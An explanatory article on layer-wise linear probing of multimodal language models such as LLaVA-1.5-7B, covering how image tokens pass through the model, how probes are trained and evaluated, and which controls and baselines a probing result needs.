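# Layer-wise linear probing of multimodal language models: finding where visual information is processed

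## How does an image travel through a multimodal language model?

Layer-wise linear probing finds the depth at which a neural network holds some piece of information in an easily readable form. A researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, collects the vectors from one layer, and trains a very simple classifier to predict the labels from those vectors. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. In a multimodal large language model (multimodal LLM), which takes images as well as text, the labels might be dog breeds, and the curve would show the layers at which the classifier can tell a beagle from a basset hound.

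Reading such a curve requires some knowledge of the model's architecture, which alone determines much of what a vector at a given place in the model can contain. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example. It dates from 2023 and has about seven billion parameters, so it is now old and small, but its design is simple, its weights are public, and several of the main studies of how multimodal LLMs process images use it.

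### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), consists of a vision encoder, a small network called the projector, and a language model named Vicuna. Suppose the model receives a photograph of a beagle and is asked whether the image shows an animal, yes or no. Yu and Lee (2025) used this question in their probes of dog breeds in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*.

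The software first resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. The vision encoder is a 24-layer network called CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It divides the photograph into 24 rows of 24 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and computes one vector for each of the 576 patches. The encoder can combine information from all the patches, so the vector for a patch of the dog's ear already contains some information about the whole dog. By default, LLaVA takes these vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, according to *LLaVa*, Hugging Face's documentation page for the software that many researchers use to run the model.

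The projector then maps each patch's vector to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length that Vicuna uses for words. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector has two layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them. Each output vector takes up one position in the language model's input, as a piece of a word would, and that position is called an image token. An image token's vector need not resemble any word's, because the projector can produce a different vector for every patch of every photograph, while Vicuna's vocabulary holds one fixed vector per word piece.

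Training makes these vectors usable. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the first LLaVA was trained in two stages. In the first, the encoder and the language model were frozen, and only the projector was trained, on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, the projector and the language model were trained together on questions and answers about images. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so if CLIP had discarded some detail of a dog's coat, the projector and the language model could not recover it.

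The language model receives all of this as one sequence. In the documented prompt format, a label for the user's turn comes first, then the 576 image tokens, then the question, then a label that opens the assistant's turn. The last token in the sequence is the end of that second label, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position.

### Thirty-two layers of additions

Vicuna-7B passes this sequence through 32 layers, also called blocks. After each layer, every position has a vector of 4,096 numbers, called its hidden state (some papers call it a token embedding). The image tokens for a single photograph produce 576 × 32 = 18,432 of these vectors, or about 75 million numbers.

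Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update that each layer performs as a sum, leaving out some normalisation steps. For position *i* and layer ℓ it reads:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

Here h is the hidden state, a is the output of the layer's attention module, and f is the output of its feed-forward network. The old vector h(i, ℓ−1) appears unchanged on the right-hand side because the layer adds to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. This is called the residual connection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and stress that whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it.

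If a classifier can read an animal's breed from the hidden state at layer 20, the breed may still have been computed earlier. Layer 8 may have written the information, and the residual connection may have carried it to layer 20. A rise in the classifier's accuracy from one layer to the next is better evidence of processing at that layer than high accuracy is, but the layer may only have rearranged information that was already there.

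The feed-forward network f works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to 11,008 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. Attention is the only module that moves information between positions, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Vicuna-7B has 32 attention heads per layer. In each head, position *i* has a query vector, and every position *j* that it can attend to has a key vector and a value vector. The score for each *j* is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by a constant. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the value vectors. The layer passes the heads' outputs through a final set of learned weights and adds the result to the hidden state of position *i*.

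After layer 32, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the scores to probabilities. For the beagle, "Yes" should have the highest probability.

Papers number layers differently, which matters when comparing their results. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, number the input vectors as layer 0 and the outputs of the blocks as layers 1 to 32. Other papers number the first block 0, so their number for any given block is one lower.

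At layer 0, the input, the last token's vector is the fixed vocabulary entry for the end of the assistant's label, so it is identical for every photograph and every question. A classifier trained on that vector could do no better than guess. Any information about the beagle in the last token's vector at later layers must have arrived through attention, either directly from the image tokens or through the question tokens in between.

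### What the causal mask rules out

Language models of this kind generate text from left to right, and during training they must not have access to the words they are supposed to predict. A causal mask prevents this by setting the attention score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Each position can therefore use information only from itself and earlier positions.

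In the usual prompt, the image tokens come before the question. At layer 0 they are projected patches and contain no information about the question. At each later layer, up to layer 32, an image token combines only positions at or before its own, and none of these contain information about the question either. The hidden states of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are therefore the same whatever the user asks, so a researcher who compares them under two different questions collects the same vectors twice. The last token comes after both the image and the question and can combine the two, which is why Yu and Lee read their hidden states there.

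Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tested how the order of image and question affects the hidden states of image patches in Qwen3-VL, a newer model family from Alibaba. They compared these states with those from a prompt containing only the image, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question after the image, the mean similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the 0.09 difference from 1 to the system message before the image. With the question first, the mean fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the patches that changed most. The shift in the mean is modest but uneven across the image, and when they translated the patches' hidden states into vocabulary words, the words had moved towards the subject of the question.

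LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.1% on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about which objects an image contains, when the question came after the image. When the question came first, the model answered "Yes" to everything and scored 50%. The image-first prompt is therefore the natural one to probe, even though its image tokens cannot attend to the question.

### Designs that bring in the image more than once

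In LLaVA-1.5, the image enters the language model once, as 576 vectors at the input to the first layer. InternVL3.5 starts from a finer grid of 32 × 32 patches but merges each block of four into one, leaving 256 image tokens, according to the appendix of *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges patches in the same way, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a larger change. The model takes vectors from three levels of the vision encoder, projects them separately, and adds them to the hidden states of the image tokens in the first three decoder layers. If breeds become easier to read from Qwen3-VL's image tokens between layers 1 and 3, most of the improvement may therefore come from these encoder vectors rather than from the language model's own computation.

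How much the extra entries affect the answer depends on the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and fed the altered version through only some of the entries. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65 to 74% of the answers about the object changed when the blue version entered at the bottom, and none changed when it entered at the later layers. In DeepStack, the older model from which Qwen3-VL borrows the idea, 5% changed when it entered at the bottom and 63% when it entered at the later layers. A layer-wise result from one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another, even if their diagrams look alike.

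### Why researchers want to know where

One reason to trace an image through the model is to diagnose errors. When a multimodal LLM calls a beagle a basset hound, the encoder may not have captured the difference, or the language model may have received it and failed to turn it into the right word. A better encoder would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) gives an example from spatial judgement in two small Qwen3-VL models. A linear classifier could read the positions of objects on the ground from the language model's hidden states about as well as from exact pixel measurements. But when the models drew the scene from above, their maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width. Much of this loss occurs after the information has reached the language model.

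Saving computation is another motive. Image tokens far outnumber the words of a short question, and every layer has to process them. The pruning method in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) keeps only 192, 128 or 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. *ViCA* (2026) describes a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which text positions can attend to the image in only eight of the 32 layers: the first two, the eighth to the twelfth, and the fifteenth. If engineers knew where a model takes in visual information, they would know where such cuts are safe. This might also help them choose which layers to fine-tune (train further on new data) when retraining the whole model would take too much computation.

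### Thermometers, and what they measure

The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio froze a trained network, took the vector h at some layer, and trained only the weights W and constants b of a classifier, softmax(Wh + b). For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the entries of h and adds a constant, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities. They compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block, improving at almost every step.

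That steady improvement comes from how ResNet-50 is trained. The network ends in a linear classifier for the same categories that the probes predict, so training pushes its last layer towards vectors that a linear classifier can separate. LLaVA's training instead pushes the last token's vector towards predicting the next word. If the question is whether the image shows an animal, the answer doesn't depend on the breed, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that a probe will predict the breed more easily at layer 32 than at layer 10.

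Alain and Bengio also saw that a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information, not how much information there is in the technical sense. That ease changes with depth, but the amount of information cannot grow, because a layer can lose information about the input but cannot create any. The raw pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the breed as any vector computed from them. This rule applies to all positions taken together, since the last token by itself starts with no information about the image and gains some. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same picture as a page of raw computer code. A person who had to decide whether to run would want the photograph, even though the code contains at least as much information.

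"The model has the breed at layer 12" can mean three different things. The breed is present if some procedure, however complicated, could recover it from the hidden state. It is linearly readable, or linearly decodable, if a linear probe predicts it above a stated baseline on images not used to train the probe. The model uses it if changing that information inside the model would change the output. A sound positive probing result shows that the breed is linearly readable, and therefore present. If a probe fails, the breed may still be present in a form that no weighted sum of the vector's entries can extract.

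A linear probe's result does not show whether the model uses the information. The model's layers are nonlinear, so they could use information that a linear probe misses. They could also ignore information that a probe reads easily. The yes/no question about the beagle suggests this, since the breed may well be readable from the last token even though the answer would be "Yes" for any dog. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes linear probing as a passive diagnostic tool, distinct from methods that alter a model's internal states and observe the effect on the output. Evidence that the model uses the information has to come from such interventions.

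## How is a layer-wise probe trained, and what does its accuracy measure?

A layer-wise probe is simple to train. The steps below follow Yu and Lee's dog-breed experiment, except for the standardising step and the validation set, which come from other recent recipes.

1. Choose N classes of image and one question to ask about every image. Divide the images into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
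2. Run each image through the frozen model with that question. Discard the image if the model does not give the expected answer.
3. After each layer ℓ, store the last token's hidden state h together with the image's class y.
4. Standardise. For each entry of h, subtract its mean over the training images and divide by its standard deviation over the same images. Apply the same means and deviations to the validation and test images.
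5. For each layer separately, fit p = softmax(Wh + b) by minimising the cross-entropy L = −(1/n) Σ log p(y). The sum runs over the n training images, and p(y) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class.
6. On the test images, count how often the class with the highest probability is the correct one.
7. Plot this accuracy against ℓ to get the layer-wise profile.

For step 5, Yu and Lee used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16 images, until each probe converged. The loss is convex, so, as Alain and Bengio point out, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. But if some W separates the training images perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the loss alone doesn't determine when to stop training. A common solution is to penalise large weights. *Narrative Lookahead*, a 2026 study of how language models represent coming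 events in stories, tries five penalty strengths from 0.01 to 100 for each probe and keeps the one that performs best on validation data.

Standardising affects how a linear probe trains, but not which classes it could separate, since W can absorb any rescaling of h. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so hidden states tend to be much larger at layer 30 than at layer 3, and a single learning rate or penalty would not suit both equally well. The means and standard deviations have to be computed from the training images alone, or the test images will influence the fit. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) probed a vision-language model with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, holding out a different fifth each time. They standardised the inputs separately for each fold.

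### Why breeds, and why one question

A probe trained to tell animals from vehicles would probably score near 100% at almost every layer. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes on two text models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, came close to the maximum score at every depth on an easy version of a task. On a harder version, scores varied by layer, and the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6 points. Yu and Lee chose dog breeds because the classes are similar enough for small changes in the hidden states to cause errors.

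Asking the same question about every image prevents the probe from identifying the breed from the text alone. The last token can attend to the question, so the probe could do this if beagles came with one wording and basset hounds with another. The answer is constant too, because Yu and Lee kept only images for which the model confidently answered "yes". The profile therefore describes only images that the model handled correctly.

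Labels can leak in other ways. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo et al., 2026) trained probes on synthetic diagrams to predict properties such as the colour of the node marked A. In pilot runs, the probes were almost perfect on certain image patches because they predicted whatever colour was in the patch without identifying node A. Adding diagrams without a node A, labelled "absent", solved the problem. The problem is harder to fix with dog photographs, where a probe for huskies may partly detect snow if most of the huskies in the dataset are standing in it.

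### What 80% on 120 breeds amounts to

Suppose there are 120 breeds and the hidden states have 4,096 entries, as in LLaVA-1.5-7B. W then has 120 × 4,096 = 491,520 weights and b has 120 constants, for a total of 491,640 parameters per layer and about 15.7 million across all 32 layers. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels on up to 4,097 training images, so accuracy on the training images means very little. Researchers use random labels and untrained models to check how much of the held-out accuracy comes from the probe's capacity.

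If the 120 breeds are equally common, random guessing has an accuracy of 1/120, or 0.83%. If the probe classifies 80% of 6,000 test images correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6,000) = 0.0052, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point. Near chance, the margin is only 0.23 points, so a probe that scores 1.2% is reliably better than guessing, though still too inaccurate to identify breeds. For a single breed with 50 test images, the margin at 80% accuracy is 11 points.

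Comparisons between two layers are more precise than these margins suggest, because both probes are tested on the same images. If one probe is right and the other wrong on 300 of the 6,000 images, the 95% margin for the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 if each layer had its own test set. None of these margins accounts for how the results might change with new training images or a different kind of photograph.

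*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a probe score, such as 80% accuracy, has no fixed meaning without two reference points: a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. In one of its tests, small transformers had to combine the results of simulated studies. A probe explained 64% of the variance in a task-relevant quantity on the original kind of data and 40% on a new kind. The ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, and the floor rose from 1% to 9%. The probe therefore recovered (64 − 1)/(82 − 1) = 78% of the available range before the change and (40 − 9)/(47 − 9) = 82% after it, so its lower score did not show that the hidden states had become worse. For dog breeds, chance is the lowest sensible floor, and the ceiling is below 100% if some photographs are blurred or mislabelled.

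### Onset, peak and plateau

The onset of a profile is the first layer at which accuracy exceeds the baseline by more than sampling error. Information about the breed is detectable at that layer, but there may be far too little to identify the breed. A larger test set can move the onset to an earlier layer because it makes smaller differences from the baseline detectable. Requiring several consecutive layers to exceed the upper limit of sampling error is safer than relying on one, since some layers can exceed it by chance. If none of the 32 layers held any information about the breed and each had a 2.5% chance of exceeding the limit, an average of 0.8 layers would do so.

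The peak is the layer with the highest accuracy, and a plateau is a run of layers whose accuracies differ by no more than sampling error. If layers 14 to 22 all score between 79.6% and 80.3%, the breed is about equally readable from all nine, so it hardly matters that the maximum is at layer 19. These layers need not compute anything about breeds, since the residual connection alone could carry the information through them. If accuracy falls in later layers, the breed has become harder to read linearly. Those layers may have erased the breed information, or may only have mixed it with other features.

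The peak accuracy summarizes the curve in a single number, but it is biased upwards because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to have benefited from chance in the choice of test images. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors of the size calculated above, the best would score about 81.1% on average. The real bias would be smaller because the layers are tested on the same images, so they share much of their error.

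Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured what this choice is worth in models trained on electrical recordings of the brain. Let V(s) and T(s) be the score of the probe at layer s on validation and test data. They chose the layer ŝ with the highest V(s), reported T(ŝ), and calculated the penalty

π = max T(s) − T(ŝ),

where the maximum is over all the layers. The penalty is the amount that choosing the layer on test data would have added. Across 36 comparisons it averaged 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reached 0.191 in one case. In nine of them, the choice of method reversed the comparison between the best layer and the output layer.

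Luck doesn't explain all of that 0.034, because the validation data may also favor a layer that really is worse for the test data, and π combines the two effects. The second effect is probably a bigger problem for brain recordings than for photographs of dogs, since brain recordings vary a good deal from person to person. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports a milder case in text models, where the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in the study's main score, a partial correlation. Nine of its 12 models still did worse on test data than on validation data.

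The bias from selecting a layer on the evaluation data is easy to avoid. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer by cross-validation within the training data, so the evaluation sets cannot influence the choice. A study can also report accuracy for every layer instead of choosing one, but quoting the highest accuracy as the result would bring the bias back.

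### Information can arrive at a position, but not in the whole sequence

The rule that layers cannot create information about the input has an exact form, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the breed and S(ℓ) the hidden states of all positions at layer ℓ taken together. The mutual information I(Y; S(ℓ)) is the number of bits by which knowing S(ℓ) reduces the uncertainty about Y. For 120 equally common breeds, the uncertainty to begin with is log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits. The weights and the question are fixed, so the next layer computes S(ℓ+1) from S(ℓ) and nothing else, and therefore

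I(Y; S(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; S(ℓ)).

If a probe on the whole sequence became more accurate with depth, that would mean the breed had become easier to extract. The first three layers of Qwen3-VL are an exception because they receive extra vectors from the encoder in addition to S(ℓ).

Few researchers probe the whole sequence, because it is too big. The image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 alone have 576 × 4,096 entries, about 2.4 million, so a linear probe for 120 breeds would need 283 million weights. Researchers usually average over positions or pick one, and then the data-processing inequality no longer applies from layer to layer. For example, the last token begins with 0 bits about the breed, and attention can add up to 6.9 bits. When probe accuracy rises at that token, the accuracy curve alone cannot show whether attention brought in new information or information already there became easier to decode linearly.

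### Should a probe measure information at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that if probing is meant to show how much a hidden state reveals about a label, the thing to estimate is mutual information. A probe's cross-entropy on new data provides a lower bound:

I(Y; h) ≥ (uncertainty about Y) − (cross-entropy of the probe).

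The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true probabilities given h. If a breed probe had a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits, the hidden state would have to contain at least 5.4 of the 6.9 bits. A better probe narrows the gap, so Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex, although researchers usually prefer simple ones. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a hidden state that encodes the answer.

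BERT, the text model they studied, turns a sentence into a sequence of vectors. If different sentences always give different vectors, then in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that we could use a perfect probe to learn about language, but would learn nothing about BERT from it.

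The claim that vectors are unique was still an assumption in 2020. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved a version of it for text models that generate from left to right. With randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different last-token vectors with probability one. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof covers prompts made from a finite vocabulary, but photographs enter a multimodal LLM as continuous vectors, so it does not establish that LLaVA's last token retains the breed. It does suggest that "the information is present" is a very weak claim, since two vectors count as different even if they differ only in a distant decimal place.

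Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that avoids this. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. They restrict the reader to a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[X](Y)].

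Usable information, or 𝒱-information, is the reduction in that loss when the reader gets to see X:

I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y | nothing) − H𝒱(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only functions of the form softmax(Wh + b), this is the information that a linear probe could use. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. The message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A realistic reader can use almost none of that information until somebody decrypts the message. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it.

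*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) made the connection to probes explicit. A probe's cross-entropy estimates the loss in Xu and colleagues' definition, and the choice of 𝒱 is a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Hewitt and colleagues replied to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, which seems right for layer-wise profiles. Pimentel and colleagues had acknowledged that ease of extraction might be what matters, but warned that it is hard to define. Restricting the probe to linear functions is one workable way to define it, even though the model's own layers are nonlinear.

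On this reading, accuracy only roughly measures linearly usable information, because it records only whether the correct breed gets the highest probability. Given a photograph of a beagle, one probe may assign "beagle" a probability of 0.9, while another may assign it 0.02 and every other breed even less. Both are correct, but their losses are 0.15 and 5.6 bits. Two layers with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how clearly they separate the breeds, and a layer-by-layer profile in bits would show that difference.

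A layer's probing result also depends on the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues probed ELMo, an older text model with a layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that take context into account. When they subtracted the word vectors' score, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second had 0.16. When they instead gave every probe the word vector as an extra input, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline between the two layers came from losing information that the word vectors already contained. In a multimodal LLM, using layer ℓ−1 as the extra input would similarly show what layer ℓ makes newly readable.

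### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can miss information that a model's hidden states contain. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes used the hidden states of a model trained on sequences of Othello moves to predict whether a square was black, white or empty. They did poorly, while probes with one hidden layer did much better. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes then reached high accuracy by layer 4.

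A linear probe can fail to read a property even when the hidden state fully determines it. For a piece on a game board, let m be 1 if the piece is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The piece is black exactly when m × t = 1. A hidden state could encode m and t so that a linear probe reads each perfectly, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product, so a linear probe for colour would do no better than guessing on occupied squares.

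Information can also be spread over several positions. In the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, Yoshida and colleagues could read a node's colour or shape from single patches, but their scores for properties of the connections between nodes stayed near chance, even though they scored each layer by its best patch. In the language model, accuracy for most properties jumped at the words in the question that named the relevant nodes. The information at those words could only have come from the image, so the image's vectors must have contained it even though the single-patch probes failed to find it.

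Stronger probes can also miss information that is present. In theory, BERT's vector for a word contains at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed vector for the same word. But Pimentel and colleagues measured 0.13 bits less in BERT's vectors for Turkish, after training 50 neural probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They attribute this to the finite training data. A researcher whose linear probe fails can add a hidden layer to the probe, use more images or try other positions. Success on held-out images would establish that the breed is present, but it could still be there however many attempts failed.

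## Which controls does a probing result need?

Suppose a probe at layer 20 predicts the correct breed for 80% of new dog photographs. The language model may have contributed little to this accuracy. A flexible probe can learn arbitrary labels, the vision encoder may already have separated the breeds, the test set may contain near-copies of training photographs, and the probe may rely on something other than the dog. Each possibility needs a different control.

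### What can the probe learn by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, the older text model with two contextual layers. Each probe received the vector for one word in a sentence and had to choose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task used the same vectors and the same tags, but Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag C(v) for each word v in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. For a sentence x₁, …, x_T, the correct output is

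f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = C(x₁), …, C(x_T).

If "dog" happens to draw the adverb tag, every "dog" in the training and test data counts as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned such assignments from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can get a test word right, except by luck, only if that word also occurred in the training data. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

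On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer therefore raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, where accuracy reflects memorisation. Shrinking that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

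The same control changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the fixed word vectors, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. A half-point difference in accuracy between two layers is therefore weak evidence that one represents a property better, even if the test set is large enough to make the difference statistically reliable.

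Accuracy on a control task depends partly on how easily the probe can tell words apart from their hidden states, so random labels do not isolate the probe's own contribution, as control tasks assume they do. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on the text model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the two scores would match. The linear probe scored 48.8% on GPT-2 and 35.8% on the copy, and the MLP scored 69.6% and 45.7%.

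Selectivity and accuracy on a random copy of the model can rank probes in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a set of input vectors to prompt GPT-2 itself to output the tag. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points. Yet on the random copy of GPT-2 it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8%. By that measure, the prompting method learned the least by itself. This is a sound objection to treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone. It matters less for the comparison of ELMo's layers, because Hewitt and Liang already attributed that difference to the hidden states.

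### Random labels for photographs

Unlike words, a photograph normally appears only once in a dataset. If a researcher shuffles the labels image by image, the probe can't learn anything that carries over to new photographs, so its held-out accuracy should be at chance however flexible it is.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, ran a shuffled-label check on seven multimodal LLMs. Their probes were trained to predict, from the last token, whether one object in a rendered scene was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. With the true labels, the probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 99.8% on new scenes. With shuffled labels, it fitted all 800 training examples perfectly but scored only 23.7% on new scenes, where chance is 25%. This shows that memorising training examples did not produce the 99.8%, though properly separating the training and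 test scenes would already rule that out. The dog-photograph study *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also includes a shuffled-label check.

A held-out score above chance with shuffled labels would point to leakage. For example, exact copies of a photograph may have kept the same shuffled label in the training and test sets, or the test labels may have influenced some step of the training. However, the check misses leakage from near-duplicates, such as pictures of the same dog, if they receive independent random labels. Giving all pictures of the same dog one random label would expose it.

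A random-label control also reveals little about whether a probe could separate any two sets of inputs that really differ. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes separated hidden states for real images from those for noise images almost perfectly. As a control, the study gave random binary labels to the real-image states, and probe accuracy did not exceed 53% at any layer of any model. The paper takes this as evidence that a probe cannot separate just any two sets of inputs, but the random labels divided one set into two halves of the same kind.

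A closer analogue of Hewitt and Liang's control assigns random labels to dog breeds, as theirs does to words. Suppose the real task is to name a dog's kennel-club group, such as terrier or hound. For the control, the researcher randomly sorts the breeds into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, labels every photograph with its breed's random group, and tests the probe on new photographs of the same breeds. The control has to group breeds under shared labels, because swapping the breeds' names would leave the task unchanged for the probe.

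If the probe does as well on random groups of breeds as on real ones, its success with terriers shows that breeds can be read from the model's vectors, but not that the model represents terriers as a category. High accuracy on the random groups is quite likely, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can generally sort the average vectors of 120 breeds into any groups. Other baselines are more useful for a probe that names individual breeds.

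### How much did the vision encoder provide?

CLIP's vectors may already separate the breeds well, so the researcher should train the same kind of probe on the encoder's output and on the projector's output. If these probes score 80% and the probe at layer 20 also scores 80%, the language model has moved information about the breed to the last token without making it easier for a probe to read.

If the probe scores only 60% on the projector's output, the language model has probably added something, but part of the gain may come from pooling. A probe on the projector often averages all 576 image tokens, including those for the lawn and sofa, whereas attention can draw more heavily on the patches that show the dog. Training the projector probe on those patches alone would show how much of the gap remains. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*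 (2026) probes the encoder, the projector and every language-model layer. It suggests that the last token can also do better because the language model may turn a nonlinear visual feature into one that a linear probe can read.

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) summarises the comparison as a retention figure, which divides probe accuracy at the final layer by accuracy at the output of the adapter (the counterpart of the projector), adjusted for chance. A figure above 100% means the information has become easier for the probe to read. With encoders that had not been aligned with text, the figure rose for the words in the input but fell for the speaker's identity. A model can therefore amplify one kind of information while degrading another, and a profile for dog breeds may not hold for colours or positions.

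The choice of encoder as a baseline also matters. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the image tokens inside LLaVA-OneVision 7B did worse than the original SigLIP encoder on three of six tasks, all three of which were forms of segmentation. But the developers of LLaVA-OneVision had fine-tuned SigLIP during multimodal training, and the fine-tuned encoder already held less visual information than the original. Comparing the image tokens with only the original encoder would have meant attributing to the language model a loss that began in the encoder. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) compares a probe on the encoder with the model's written answer, so a gap between the two could arise in the projector, the language model or both.

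The last token at layer 0 is a poor baseline because it always scores at chance. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, used a harder baseline, the image tokens at layer 0. They probed video-language models for whether the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer a question. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset, the image tokens at layer 0 already reached 0.654, and the best readout from the language model reached 0.874. The language-model layers therefore improved on the layer-0 image tokens by 0.22, while the gain over guessing was 0.37.

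### Would an untrained language model do as well?

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared probes on trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, with probes on an untrained LSTM with random weights. When trained on all the labelled data, probes on the untrained network were only 3 percentage points behind those on the best trained model at predicting parts of speech, and 8 points behind on a more detailed set of grammatical tags. When trained on 1% of the labelled data, they were less accurate than probes on any of the trained models, and less accurate than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag.

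Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. This is possible even with a random network, which mixes its inputs without destroying them, so nearby words can still be identified from its vectors. They tested the idea by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. Training had made nearby words harder to identify, although it had made grammar easier to learn from few examples.

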